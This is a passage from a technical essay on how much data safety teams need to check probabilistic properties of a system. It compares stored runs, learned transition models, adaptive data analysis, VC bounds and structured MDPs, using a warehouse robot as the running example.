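Despite the impossibility result, a team can still learn a model for one LTL formula. Perez and colleagues do this for decision processes, where the goal is to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. They show that the amount of data must depend on more than the number of states, using the safety formula G s₀, "stay in state s₀ forever". One action always keeps the system in s₀, which satisfies the formula. The other leaves s₀ with a small probability p, so choosing it every time eventually violates the formula. A learner can't distinguish the actions until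 it has seen the system leave s₀, which can take arbitrarily long as p gets smaller.

Perez and colleagues measure how long a run must be to reveal its long-term behaviour. Under a fixed policy, the system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that group. The ε-recurrence time T is the shortest run length that, with probability at least 1 − ε, is enough to visit every state in such a group at least twice. For a decision process, T is the largest such value across all policies that always take the same action in the same state.

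When the policy is fixed and T is known, the team only needs to draw runs of length T and count those whose final group of states satisfies the formula. Stopping each run at T adds an error of at most ε to the sampling error. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs give an estimate within 0.10 of the true value.

To find the best policy, their algorithm, ω-PAC, learns a transition table as follows:

1. Treat every state-action pair with fewer than k samples as if it led to certain success.
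2. Compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formula in this optimistic model.
3. Run the policy for T steps in the real system and update the table.
4. Repeat until every state the policy can reach in T steps, according to the model, has at least k samples for each of its actions.

The optimism makes the algorithm explore, because it rates a pair highly until the table contains enough data about it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within 6ε of the best possible. While learning, the algorithm may use policies that fall more than 9ε short of the best possible, but with probability at least 1 − 2δ it does so for at most about S³AT³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

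This doesn't contradict the result for all of LTL, because S and T depend on the formula. The states must also record how much of the formula the run has satisfied. For the coin formula with k = 10,000, that means recording the number of tosses and heads so far, which takes about 50 million combinations, and T is at least 10,000. The bound is finite for each formula but has no upper limit over all formulas.

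The team also has to know T or an upper limit on it. Perez and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit based only on the number of states and the smallest transition probability. With 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.01, the limit is about 10²⁰³ steps, so in practice the team would need some other knowledge of the system.

Even when T is small, the theorem requires a lot of data. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two places while avoiding a trap. The problem had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The formula leaves out a union bound over the possible next states, which would increase that number by about a third. The algorithm finished in about 40 minutes, and they never saw it return a suboptimal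 policy. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

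## Properties named only after the data are collected

Safety teams rarely know every property they will need when they collect their data. The warehouse may change its layout, an accident elsewhere may suggest a new kind of failure, or a regulator may write a new rule. This looks like a strong reason to learn a full model:

1. The team does not know which properties it will have to check later.
2. The next property could therefore be any event on a ten-step run.
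3. To be ready for it, the team needs estimates that are accurate for every event.
4. Only a model that is accurate in total variation provides them.

The third step is the weak one. If someone picks a property without using the data, the team only needs its estimate for that property to be probably accurate, which is a pointwise guarantee. If the choice can depend on the errors in the team's sample, the team needs accurate estimates for every event at once. The guarantee it needs therefore depends on what the person naming the property knows about the data, and hardly at all on when they name it.

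### A property chosen without the data

Suppose the team records 738 runs. A year later, a regulator who has never seen the runs asks how likely the robot is to enter the loading bay twice in ten steps. The team counts how many of the stored runs include this event. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the runs are independent of the question, just as they would be if the regulator had chosen it before the first run. The answer requires 738 runs, the same as for any single property, whereas a table accurate for every event would take as much data as 2.86 million runs contain, even by the sharper of the earlier bounds.

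The team has to store the full runs, because a tally of collisions would be no use to the regulator. The runs take little space, since all 738 contain a total of 7,380 states, fewer than the 10,000 entries in the transition table.

Statisticians have a similar rule for regression, where an analyst predicts a response, such as blood pressure, from several other variables. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) note in *Valid post-selection inference* that an analyst who chooses the variables without looking at the responses can still use the ordinary confidence intervals.

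If the team expects K such properties and wants a guarantee that holds for all of them at once, the union bound adds a term proportional to log K to the number of runs required, so 2,120 runs cover 1,000 properties. The team doesn't need to know K in advance, because it can give the i-th property a share 6/(π²i²) of the failure probability δ, and these shares add up to 1 over an infinite list. The thousandth property then needs about 3,600 runs, and the millionth about 6,400.

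These figures assume that nobody chooses a later property based on an earlier answer, since every answer reveals something about the stored runs. A regulator who has read the team's report on its recorded collisions also can no longer choose properties independently of the data.

### A property chosen after looking at the data

Suppose a distribution has 200 equally likely outcomes and the team draws 200 samples. If someone names half of the outcomes in advance, the observed frequency of that event has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 0.035. Now suppose someone looks at the draws first. On average, the outcomes divide up like this:

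| Times drawn | Number of outcomes | Share of the draws | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Once | 74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| More than once | 53 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The event "one of the outcomes drawn more than once" has an observed frequency of 0.63 but a true probability of 0.26. This error of 0.37 is more than ten times the standard error for an event named in advance.

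An engineer can make this mistake unintentionally. Suppose she reads the robot's recorded collisions, notices that most of them followed a left turn out of the third aisle while carrying a load, and adds this as a new property. Its frequency in those runs probably overestimates its true rate, because she noticed the pattern partly by chance.

A union bound has to cover every property she might have written, not only the ones she checks, because she would have written different ones if the runs had come out differently. Berk and colleagues base their method on the fact that the error of an item chosen from a family is at most the largest error in the family, whatever rule someone uses to choose it. A guarantee that holds for the whole family at once therefore holds for the chosen item, even if someone chose it on a hunch that nobody wrote down.

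The engineer can therefore look at the data as much as she likes if she commits to a family of properties beforehand. With 2,120 runs, she can pick any of 1,000 listed properties for any reason. With about 19,500 runs, she can write any formula of up to 20 symbols in the notation of the previous section. She needs a full model only if she wants to choose from all events.

### The same trade in classical statistics

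Statisticians faced this choice long before learned world models existed. An experimenter who measures several groups often wants to estimate contrasts, which are weighted sums of the group averages whose weights add up to zero. One example is the average of groups 1 and 2 minus the average of groups 3 and 4. Bonferroni's correction covers a list of contrasts that the experimenter picks in advance, as NIST's *Bonferroni's method* explains. Scheffé's method covers all of the infinitely many possible contrasts at once, so the experimenter can choose one after seeing the results.

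Each method multiplies the standard error of a contrast by a constant. For r groups and n measurements in total, Scheffé's constant is

√((r − 1) · F),

where F is the value that an F distribution with r − 1 and n − r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. NIST's *Scheffe's method* works through an example with four groups of five measurements. At 95% confidence, the constant is 3.12, compared with 2.12 for one contrast named in advance.

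Bonferroni's constant for m contrasts comes from Student's t distribution with 16 degrees of freedom, at a failure probability of 0.05/m. It is below Scheffé's 3.12 for up to seven contrasts and above it for eight or more. Bonferroni's correction is therefore the better choice for an experimenter who lists up to seven contrasts in advance. With eight or more, Scheffé's method gives narrower intervals and also lets the experimenter choose any contrast later. This fits the rule of thumb in Penn State's *Other Pairwise Mean Comparison Methods*, which is to use Bonferroni when there are about as many contrasts as groups.

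The crossover rises quickly with the number of groups. For 100 groups and plenty of data, Scheffé's constant is about 11.1, and Bonferroni's reaches that value only at about 4 × 10²⁶ contrasts. The sample size needed for a given width grows with the square of the constant, so a list of 1,000 contrasts takes about four times as much data as a single contrast, and covering every contrast takes about 32 times as much. The same pattern held for a row of the robot's transition table, where the crossover was about 6 × 10²⁹ events.

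Regression falls between the two. With p candidate variables, an analyst can form up to p · 2^(p−1) different coefficients (5,120 for ten variables), since a variable's coefficient depends on which others are in the model. Berk and colleagues widen the intervals enough to cover all of these coefficients at once, and the intervals are never wider than Scheffé's. Depending on how the variables are related, the width grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, so the required sample size grows at a rate between log p and p. An analyst who searches all the models for the most significant coefficient needs the full width. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows that inference after an arbitrary selection is equivalent to simultaneous inference.

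### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A person who never sees the runs can still learn about them by asking questions. Computer scientists study this as adaptive data analysis, in which each question may depend on all the previous answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the theoretical work on how many such questions can be answered accurately from one sample.

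Suppose the team has stored 2,120 runs, enough to check 1,000 properties fixed in advance. An outsider asks about 999 meaningless properties, each of which assigns "yes" or "no" to every possible run by coin toss. As long as no single run is very likely, each property's true probability is close to one half. By chance, its frequency in the stored runs is slightly above or below one half, and the outsider notes which answer is more common. The outsider then asks about a thousandth property, "the run gives the more common answer on most of the other 999".

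A new run satisfies this property with probability one half, but about 71% of the stored runs satisfy it, because they are the runs that made those answers more common. The estimates for the first 999 questions are all likely to be accurate to within 0.05, while the estimate for the last question is off by about 0.21. About 53 preliminary questions are enough to produce an average error of 0.05 in the last estimate. To keep the error that low after 999 questions, the team would need about 40,000 runs.

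An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst with 1,000 samples of, say, 500 measurements that are pure noise with an average of zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, then combines all 500 into a score with matching signs. If the score, like each measurement, is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its true average is zero, but its average in the sample is about 0.56. For a combination fixed in advance, the standard error would be only 0.03. Dwork and colleagues also point to Kaggle's data-science competitions, where entrants repeatedly test their programs on the same hidden data. The results are often noticeably worse when the organisers score the final entries on unused data.

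### A policy found by searching the model

Engineers often learn a model in order to search it, for instance for the policy with the lowest collision probability. Such a search can lead to results where the model is wrong, even without access to the true probabilities. In the example with 200 outcomes, searching the observed frequencies for the most probable set of 53 outcomes selects those drawn most often, and the model overstates their combined probability by 0.37 on average.

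Suppose the robot has four actions in each of its 100 states. The actions have identical effects, and each causes a collision with probability 0.01. The team has 500 samples of each action in each state, or 200,000 transitions in all. A planner picks the action with the lowest estimated risk in every state. The lowest of the four estimates averages about 0.0056, so the model's estimate of the chance of a collision within ten steps is about 0.055, while the true chance is 0.096.

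For a policy fixed in advance, some estimates would be too high and others too low. If the robot passed through ten different states, the standard error of the model's answer would be only about 0.013. But the planner selects the underestimates, so the errors add up. It has in effect searched 4¹⁰⁰ policies, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to the number of states.

Yin and Wang found that a rough table is enough to identify a nearly best policy for one reward fixed in advance, once the allowed error is small enough, so searching does not always reintroduce the factor of S. The danger grows when the search can also choose the property, or when the team trusts the model's estimate despite having too little data even for the single reward.

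In either case, the team can check the result with 738 fresh runs of the chosen policy. These runs are independent of the search, so the number needed does not depend on how many policies the planner considered.

### What it costs to keep answering

The safest routine is to draw fresh runs for every new property. This takes 738 runs per property for a pointwise guarantee, or 2.1 million runs in total for a uniform guarantee on 1,000 properties. The team can avoid most of these runs by checking properties in rounds. If it checks 200 properties at a time and studies the results before choosing the next 200, it needs fresh runs only at the start of each round. Five sets of 2,120 runs, or 10,600 in total, are then enough for all 1,000 properties.

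Dwork and colleagues also have an algorithm that doesn't require the user to specify where the rounds begin. It moves on to new data only when an answer differs from the result on a separate reserve of data. But with their published constants, five rounds at the robot's accuracy would take nearly 29 million runs, more than would be needed to draw fresh runs for every property.

Another remedy is to reuse the runs but add a little random noise to every answer. The outsider's attack relies on tiny differences between each frequency and one half. If the noise is much larger than those differences, the outsider can no longer tell which frequencies are above one half and which are below. Dwork and colleagues make this precise with differential privacy, a standard developed to protect people's records. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability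 of any output. Anything the outsider computes from such answers is also differentially private, so the next question can depend only weakly on the particular runs in the sample.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the analysis. Answering k adaptive questions requires k/ε² samples if the answers are exact frequencies and √k/ε² if they are noisy, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors.

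The constants in these bounds matter at the robot's scale. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found that the earlier bounds improve on fresh samples only when the sample and the number of rounds are both large. They derived a tighter formula, which requires about 414,000 runs to answer 1,000 adaptive questions with ε = δ = 0.05, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01. For fewer than about 70 questions, using fresh runs for each question still takes fewer runs in total.

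Rogers and colleagues then propose a method called Guess and Check, which requires less data when nobody is trying to cause errors:

1. Split the runs at random into a working set and a reserve.
2. Answer each question from the working set, by any method, and state an error margin.
3. Compare the answer with the frequency in the reserve. If they are close enough, release the answer unchanged.
4. If they are too far apart, release a rounded answer from the reserve instead, and use stricter tests from then on.

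When a question passes the check, all that is learned about the reserve is that the question passed, so the reserve stays nearly unused. For the robot, a reserve of about 14,800 runs is enough for 1,000 questions if all of them pass and half of the 0.05 margin is allowed for errors in the reserve. A working set of the same size brings the total to about 30,000 runs.

| How the team handles 1,000 properties | Runs needed |
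|---|---|
| All chosen without the data | 2,120 |
| Five rounds, with fresh runs for each round | 10,600 |
| Guess and Check, if every check passes | about 30,000 |
| Noisy answers, against any questioner | about 414,000 |
| Fresh runs for every property | 2.1 million |

A team that knows how its analysis works can choose between these methods in advance. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting the data when an analysis has only two rounds and adding Gaussian noise when it has many.

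### The limit on adaptive questions

Noise raises the number of adaptive questions that n samples can support from about n to about n², for a fixed accuracy. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that efficient algorithms cannot go much further. They describe a questioner who knows the true distribution but not the sample, and who works out the sample one item at a time:

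1. The questioner asks about n² questions, designed so that accurate answers give away one of the stored samples. The design comes from fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace pirated copies to a buyer.
2. The questions are encrypted so that an answering algorithm can read only the parts that concern samples it holds. It therefore cannot use the questions to learn about the rest of the distribution.
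3. The questioner leaves out the sample just identified and repeats the process until only a few remain unknown.
4. Nearly the whole sample is now known, so it is easy to write a question on which it is unrepresentative.

With n samples to identify, this takes about n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014) reduced this to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, using a code that identifies all the samples in one continuing exchange. Efficient algorithms can answer about n² questions, so this limit is nearly exact. The proofs of the n³ and n² limits both assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. By contrast, n samples can support exponentially many questions if the questions are fixed in advance.

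The answers need randomness if the questioner has unlimited computing power. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a sample of size n, such a questioner can make any deterministic method fail after about n log n questions. If the questioner's computing power is limited, a deterministic method can extract a few random bits from the sample and stretch them into enough artificial noise to answer about n² questions.

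Researchers have not settled how the number of samples needed depends on ε. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), the known lower bound for k questions grows with √k/ε, whereas the noisy method needs √k/ε². At ε = 0.05, the two differ by a factor of 20. These results assume independent samples, and *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers know much less about correlated data. The steps within a run depend on one another, so the robot's team should count each whole run as one sample.

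### Where a full model becomes worthwhile

The attacks work only when there are many more possible outcomes than samples. Steinke and Ullman note that if the number of samples, n, is far larger than the number of outcomes, the observed distribution is close to the true one in total variation, so the sample can answer every question accurately. The robot has far too many possible runs to collect that many samples, but a transition table that is accurate for every event on a ten-step run gives the same guarantee for those events. The team can publish such a table and let anyone search it for any of them.

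This lowers the crossover to about 41,000 adaptive questions, a number that a team might reach. At that point, by the formula of Rogers and colleagues, noisy answers need 2.86 million runs, as many as the table needs. With the same bound for the table, the earlier crossovers were about 1,300 properties for fresh runs and a number with over 6,000 digits for shared runs. The 41,000 figure depends on the best formula available for noisy answers, and a tighter analysis would raise it.

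A method called private multiplicative weights could raise it much further. It keeps a rough estimate of the whole distribution and corrects it only when the estimate leads to a wrong answer to a question. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) explains that the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but that the computation often takes time exponential in the dimension of the data. In its basic form, the method would need to store a weight for each of the robot's 10²⁰ possible runs.

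### When the "unsafe" label is also unknown

So far we have assumed that anyone who reads a run can tell whether it satisfies a property. But for some properties, human inspectors may have to decide whether a manoeuvre was unsafe, and two inspectors may disagree about the same one. The team then has to estimate from samples how often each action in each state is labelled "unsafe", and it has to do this separately for each of the N standards it wants to check.

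Zhang and colleagues study this problem with rewards in place of labels. When the rewards are known, the number of runs needed eventually stops growing with N, the number of rewards. When the learner has to estimate the rewards, the paper's table lists any bound that does not depend on N as infinite, so no finite number of runs can guarantee good policies for an unlimited number of rewards at once.

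The number of unknowns is a first indication of why. The robot's transition table has S²A entries, and N sets of labels add SAN more, so the labels outnumber the transitions once N exceeds S. Each standard the team adds needs its own estimates but leaves the transition table unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues divide all possible rewards into a fine grid to show that, for known rewards, the amount of data needed has an upper limit. Two rewards in the same cell have nearly the same best policies, so the learner only has to succeed once for each of a finite number of cells. This argument does not work for sampled labels, because two standards with exactly the same true rates of "unsafe" still have different random errors in their samples.

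For example, suppose the robot has tried an action 20 times in some state, and inspectors would label it unsafe half the time under every standard. For any one standard, the chance that all 20 labels are "safe" is about one in a million. With a million standards and independent labels, there is about a 61% chance that the action gets 20 "safe" labels under at least one of them. Each extra trial doubles the number of standards needed for the same chance of error.

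Only the uniform guarantee, which must hold for all properties at once, requires infinite data. If the team wants a probably accurate answer for each property considered on its own, the amount of data needed does not grow with the number of properties, N. For a guarantee covering a finite list, it grows with log N, as usual, but without the upper limit that a full transition model provides when the properties are known in advance.

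### Questions that neither stored runs nor a model can answer

Both routes depend on what the team recorded. If the records omit the positions of people in the warehouse, the team cannot calculate how often the robot came within a metre of someone. The team can reduce the risk of such gaps by recording more variables than its current properties require. Extra variables don't increase the number of samples needed with stored runs, but they multiply the number of states in a transition table. The number of samples needed to cover every event in the table grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

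Ten-step runs also cannot show directly what happens at step fifteen. A user can still compute an answer from the table by continuing the recursion, but that answer assumes the transition probabilities stay the same after step ten, which the runs cannot confirm. If the battery weakens after twelve steps and the states do not include its charge, the table will be wrong no matter how many ten-step runs were used to build it. The robot may also reach states after step ten that it never visited during the runs, and the table has no data for those.

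A change of policy creates a similar problem, because the stored runs come from the policy the robot followed when the team recorded them. If that policy picked one of four actions at random at every step, only about one run in a million would match all ten choices of a new policy that never randomises. Finding 738 matching runs would take about 774 million recorded ones. A table needs far fewer, because it can combine steps from different runs. The need to check new policies is a better reason to learn a model than not knowing the future properties, and it applies even if the team has only one property to check.

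The table still needs data on every action that the new policy takes. For each action, state and step, Ridel and Cohen divide how often the new policy takes that action by how often the old policy, which collected the data, took it. The sum of these ratios determines how much data the team needs to evaluate the new policy. They show that some exploration policy keeps the sum to at most S · A · H for every new policy. For the robot with four actions, this bound is 4,000. If the old policy never took an action that the new one uses, the sum is infinite, and more runs under the old policy will not reduce it.

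## Families of properties that need less than a full model

Many useful families of properties lie between a list of named properties and the set of all events. A safety team may want to check every threshold on one measurement, or every weighting of a few risks. It may also know facts about the robot that rule out most transition tables. Either kind of structure can make a guarantee much easier to obtain, but the guarantee depends on the structure being real.

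### How many patterns a family can produce

The union bound uses the number of properties, but the relevant number is how many different ways they can sort the runs. Suppose each run includes one emergency stop, and the family contains the property "the stopping distance exceeds x" for every x. If two runs have stopping distances of 2 and 5 metres, a threshold of 1 metre picks out both, 3 metres picks out only the second, and 6 metres picks out neither. No threshold picks out only the first.

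A family shatters a set of runs if, for every subset, some property in the family holds for exactly the runs in that subset. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. Although there are infinitely many thresholds, they can shatter a single run but never a pair, so their VC dimension is 1. The family "the stopping distance is between x and y" has dimension 2, because no interval contains the shortest and longest of three distances without the middle one. A list of 1,000 properties has dimension at most 9, since shattering ten runs requires at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 properties. The sets of next states in one row of the robot's table have dimension 100, and the LTL formulas, which no amount of data can cover, have infinite dimension.

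In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved a uniform bound in which the dimension V does the work of log N. The proof compares the k sampled runs with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Only the yes-or-no patterns on these 2k runs matter, and a family of dimension V can produce at most (2ek/V)^V of them. A union bound over the patterns gives

P(some estimate is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 · (2ek/V)^V · e^(−kε²/8).

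Later refinements reduced the number of runs to a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/ε². For one row of the transition table, V equals S, and this matches the optimal bound that Canonne gives.

The constants in the 1971 version are large. With ε = δ = 0.05, it requires about 54,000 runs when the dimension V is 1. When V is about 72, it requires 2.86 million runs, which is as many as the sharper of the earlier bounds requires for a full transition table. The formula shows how the number of runs grows, but a team checking a particular family can often find a much tighter bound.

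### Every threshold on one quantity

For thresholds, the better bound is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality of 1956, with a constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990. Let F(x) be the probability that the stopping distance is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the fraction of k runs in which it is. Then

P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for some x) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single property, so 738 runs cover every threshold. A union bound over 1,000 thresholds would require 2,120. The extra runs are unnecessary here because the errors are closely related. If the estimate is too high at 3 metres, it is probably too high at 3.1 metres. However, exact binomial intervals need only about 400 runs for one property, so covering every threshold takes a bit less than twice as many runs as covering one.

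In 2024, Budde and colleagues recommended the inequality for estimating expected rewards and noted that nobody had yet used it in statistical model checking. In 2025, Budde and colleagues extended it to other summaries of a distribution, including quantiles (such as the distance within which the robot stops in 90% of runs) and the average over the worst runs. The intervals for these summaries all follow from the same band around F̂, so if the band is correct, all the intervals are too.

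The chain with 17 billion states models coupon collecting, and the quantity being estimated is the number of draws. With 100 runs, the method gave an interval of 9–11 draws for the 30% quantile and 4.56–10.14 for the average over the lowest 30% of outcomes. With 1,000 runs, the intervals narrowed to 10–11 and 7.28–9.21. The method gave no upper limit for the overall average, because a few extremely long runs could raise it by any amount.

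Some quantiles stay uncertain however much data is collected. For example, if a quantity is 1 or 2 with probability exactly one half each, its median is 1 by the usual definition. But the median would be 2 if the probability of 1 were even slightly below one half, and no finite amount of data can rule that out.

The inequality applies to one quantity, which the team must choose before looking at the data. Suppose instead that a regulator will later set a separate stopping limit for each of 100 zones. A set of one run from each zone can be shattered, so the family has VC dimension 100. The regulator can turn the property into "the stop happens in one of these zones" by setting very low limits in some zones and very high ones in others. If stops are equally likely in every zone, 738 runs leave an average error of about 0.15 on the worst set of zones, three times what the team allows.

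### Weighted sums of a few properties

Suppose a customer judges the robot by a weighted average of d basic probabilities, such as collision, late delivery and a flat battery, with weights that add up to 1. For a fixed policy, estimating all of the infinitely many possible averages takes no more runs than estimating the basic probabilities, because if every basic estimate is within ε of the truth, so is every weighted average of them. The 1,199 shared runs needed for ten basic properties are also enough for every weighted average.

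The probability of a logical combination of properties is generally not a weighted sum of their individual probabilities. The probability of "a collision or a late delivery" is the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability of both, so the team would need to add "both" as another basic property. Five conditions divide the runs into 2⁵ = 32 groups, and every logical combination of the conditions is a set of these groups. The union bound for sets then requires about 5,000 runs. With ten conditions, there are 1,024 groups and the bound requires about 143,000 runs.

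The weights matter much more when the team has to find the best policy for each customer, because the best policy changes with the weights. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study this problem for self-driving cars, among other examples: one passenger wants a steady ride, another wants fast acceleration, and the car has to be ready for both before it meets either. The learner explores without knowing the weights and must then produce a nearly best policy for any weights. For small ε, their algorithm needs about

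min{d, S} · H³SA / ε²

runs, apart from logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can need fewer than the same expression with H² in place of H³.

The factor min{d, S} connects the two routes. Checking a list of N rewards multiplies the number of runs by log N. To cover all weightings of d rewards, the proof uses a fine grid over the possible weights and applies the union bound to the grid points. The grid has roughly (1/ε)^d points, and the logarithm of that is d times a logarithmic term. But each row of the transition table only has to average S numbers, one for each next state. A grid over those numbers has roughly (1/ε)^S points, so the factor is at most S however many basic rewards there are. The bound therefore rises from the number of runs for a single reward at d = 1 to the number for every reward once d reaches S, in line with the S² lower bound. For the robot, five basic rewards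 would take about a twentieth as many runs as covering everything.

Wu and colleagues also report an error in the earlier proof of the UCBZero algorithm's bound for a list of N rewards. The repair they describe adds another factor of S, which would cancel the advantage of having a short list. Their own algorithm keeps the advantage and needs log N · H⁴SA/ε² runs when the transition probabilities change from step to step.

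If a customer's reward differs from the nearest weighted sum of the basic rewards by at most η at each step, replacing it with that sum changes any policy's value by at most Hη. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best by at most 2Hη more than promised. If the reward is far from every weighted sum, the guarantee gives no useful limit. But the algorithm uses only the number of basic rewards, d, to decide where to explore, not the rewards themselves, so the team can keep its data and continue exploring with a larger d.

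### Sparse rows and shared parameters

The team may also need less data if it knows which states can follow each state, because a robot can usually reach only a few positions in a single step. If each state has at most five possible successors, each row has 2⁵ sets of next states to cover instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) apply Weissman's inequality with the number of possible successors in the exponent in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*.

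In the simple bound for ten-step runs, this reduces the samples per row from 1.54 million to about 221,000. In the rough estimate for runs that start at the dock, S² becomes 5S, and the total falls from a million runs to 50,000.

If the list of successors is wrong, the error will probably show up in the data. If a state's unlisted successors have a combined probability of more than 0.000035, the chance of seeing none of them in 221,000 samples is below 0.0005. If their combined probability is no higher than that in any row, they add less than 0.0004 to the error over ten steps. This check needs that many samples of each row, which rarely visited states may not get.

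Different rows can also share the same unknown numbers. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that crosses a grid to deliver a package. The grid has five types of terrain, each with its own probability of slipping, so the model has five unknowns however many positions the grid contains. Using estimates of these probabilities, the model predicts an average journey of 25.51 steps, while the true average is 21.62. The derivatives show how strongly the prediction depends on each slipping probability, and how much one more sample should change the upper limit on the journey time.

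| Terrain | Samples | Estimated slip probability | True slip probability | Derivative of predicted steps | Change in upper limit from one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

The prediction is most sensitive to terrain 4, but the vehicle already has 60 samples there. The next sample should come from terrain 1, which has only 12. Terrain 3 doesn't matter, because the vehicle's route never crosses it. Badings finds that choosing samples by these derivatives needs less data than other strategies. Badings also computes the derivatives for models with more than a million states and thousands of parameters.

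Shared parameters can lower the crossover to a realistic number of properties, even when all the properties are checked on the same runs. Suppose five slipping probabilities are the only unknowns in the warehouse robot's table. By the KL divergence argument and a large-sample approximation, about 1,100 runs are then enough to learn a model that is accurate to within 0.05 for every event on ten-step runs, with 95% confidence. By a similar approximation, checking about 60 properties by counting on shared runs takes the same number of runs, so the crossover is at about 60 properties, whereas for the full table it was a number with thousands of digits.

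But suppose one of ten equally visited positions on a terrain has a wet patch, where the robot slips with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1. The pooled estimate settles at 0.15, which is 0.45 too low for the wet patch, and more samples only make the team more confident in it.

### Independent components

A machine made of ten independent components with ten states each has 10¹⁰ joint states. Without using the independence, the team would have to learn a table with 10²⁰ entries. With it, ten tables of 100 entries are enough, 1,000 in total. KL divergence adds up over independent components just as it does over the steps of a run, so the rough estimate is again the number of entries divided by 4ε²:

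| What the team assumes | Table entries | Runs, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about components | 10²⁰ | 10²² |
| Each component depends on itself and two others | 100,000 | 10 million |
| All components independent | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The machine with ten billion states therefore needs a tenth as many runs as the warehouse robot with 100 states. For this machine, learning a model takes fewer runs than checking each property separately once there are more than about 64 properties, if each check uses fresh runs. If the checks share runs, the crossover is at about e⁴⁹⁶ properties.

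Researchers call such a system a factored Markov decision process. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) describes algorithms that need an amount of data polynomial in the number of the factored model's parameters, and that number can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. The algorithms need to know which components affect which. Using the model can still be slow. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), Guestrin, Koller and colleagues approximate the solution because the work of finding an exact one can grow exponentially with the size of the factored description.

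Schnitzer and colleagues tested how much data the structure saves in practice. Their method puts an uncertainty region around each component's estimated probabilities, then finds the policy with the best guaranteed performance over all the models in those regions. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, a learner that ignored the components used a million runs. Learners that used them reached the same guarantee with far fewer, but the number depended on how they combined the regions:

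| How the learner combines the components | Runs for the same guarantee |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1,000,000 |
| Adds up their total error limits | 300,000 |
| Multiplies the lower and upper limits on each probability | 100,000 |
| Also excludes many impossible combinations | 60,000 |

Multiplying the limits is too cautious because it allows joint distributions that no set of independent components could produce. The last method adds linear constraints, called McCormick envelopes, that rule out many of these distributions.

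A factored model can give badly wrong answers if it treats dependent components as independent. Suppose each of ten components fails in 10% of runs. If the failures are independent, at least one component fails in about 65% of runs. If all ten depend on the same power supply and always fail together, that figure is only 10%. A factored model learned from the ten separate failure rates would predict 65% however much data the team collected. Counting the complete runs in which any component fails doesn't require the components to be independent, so 738 runs would reveal the error.

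### Linear Markov decision processes

Linear Markov decision processes take the idea of shared parameters further. The team describes each state and action by d known numbers, called features and written φ₁ to φ_d, and assumes that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) · μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · μ_d(s′).

The functions μ are unknown but the same for every state and action. For instance, the features of a certain turn could be 70% dry-floor behaviour and 30% wet-floor behaviour, and the team would have to learn the two behaviours. The number of states can be infinite.

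Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that about d²H⁵/ε² runs are enough to find good policies for every reward when ε is small. They also prove that even one known reward can require about d²H²/ε² runs. So, apart from factors of H, covering every reward takes no more runs than covering one, whereas in an ordinary table it takes S times as many.

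This result reflects how much data a single reward can require as much as how little is needed to cover every reward. In the hard example behind the lower bound, the learner can choose from a continuous range of actions, and the best one depends on all d unknown coordinates at once, so finding it already requires learning nearly everything. Tabular problems are a special case with d = S × A, but a single reward still takes less data there than covering all rewards, because their features are much simpler than those in the hard example.

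The full bound also has a term of d^(9/2)H⁶/ε. For the robot with ten features and ε = 0.05, the main term is 4 × 10⁹ runs, but this extra term is about 6 × 10¹¹, more than the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ runs in the earlier bound for an ordinary table. These figures again leave out constants and logarithms, but at this accuracy the theorem gives the team no reason to expect to need fewer runs than with a table.

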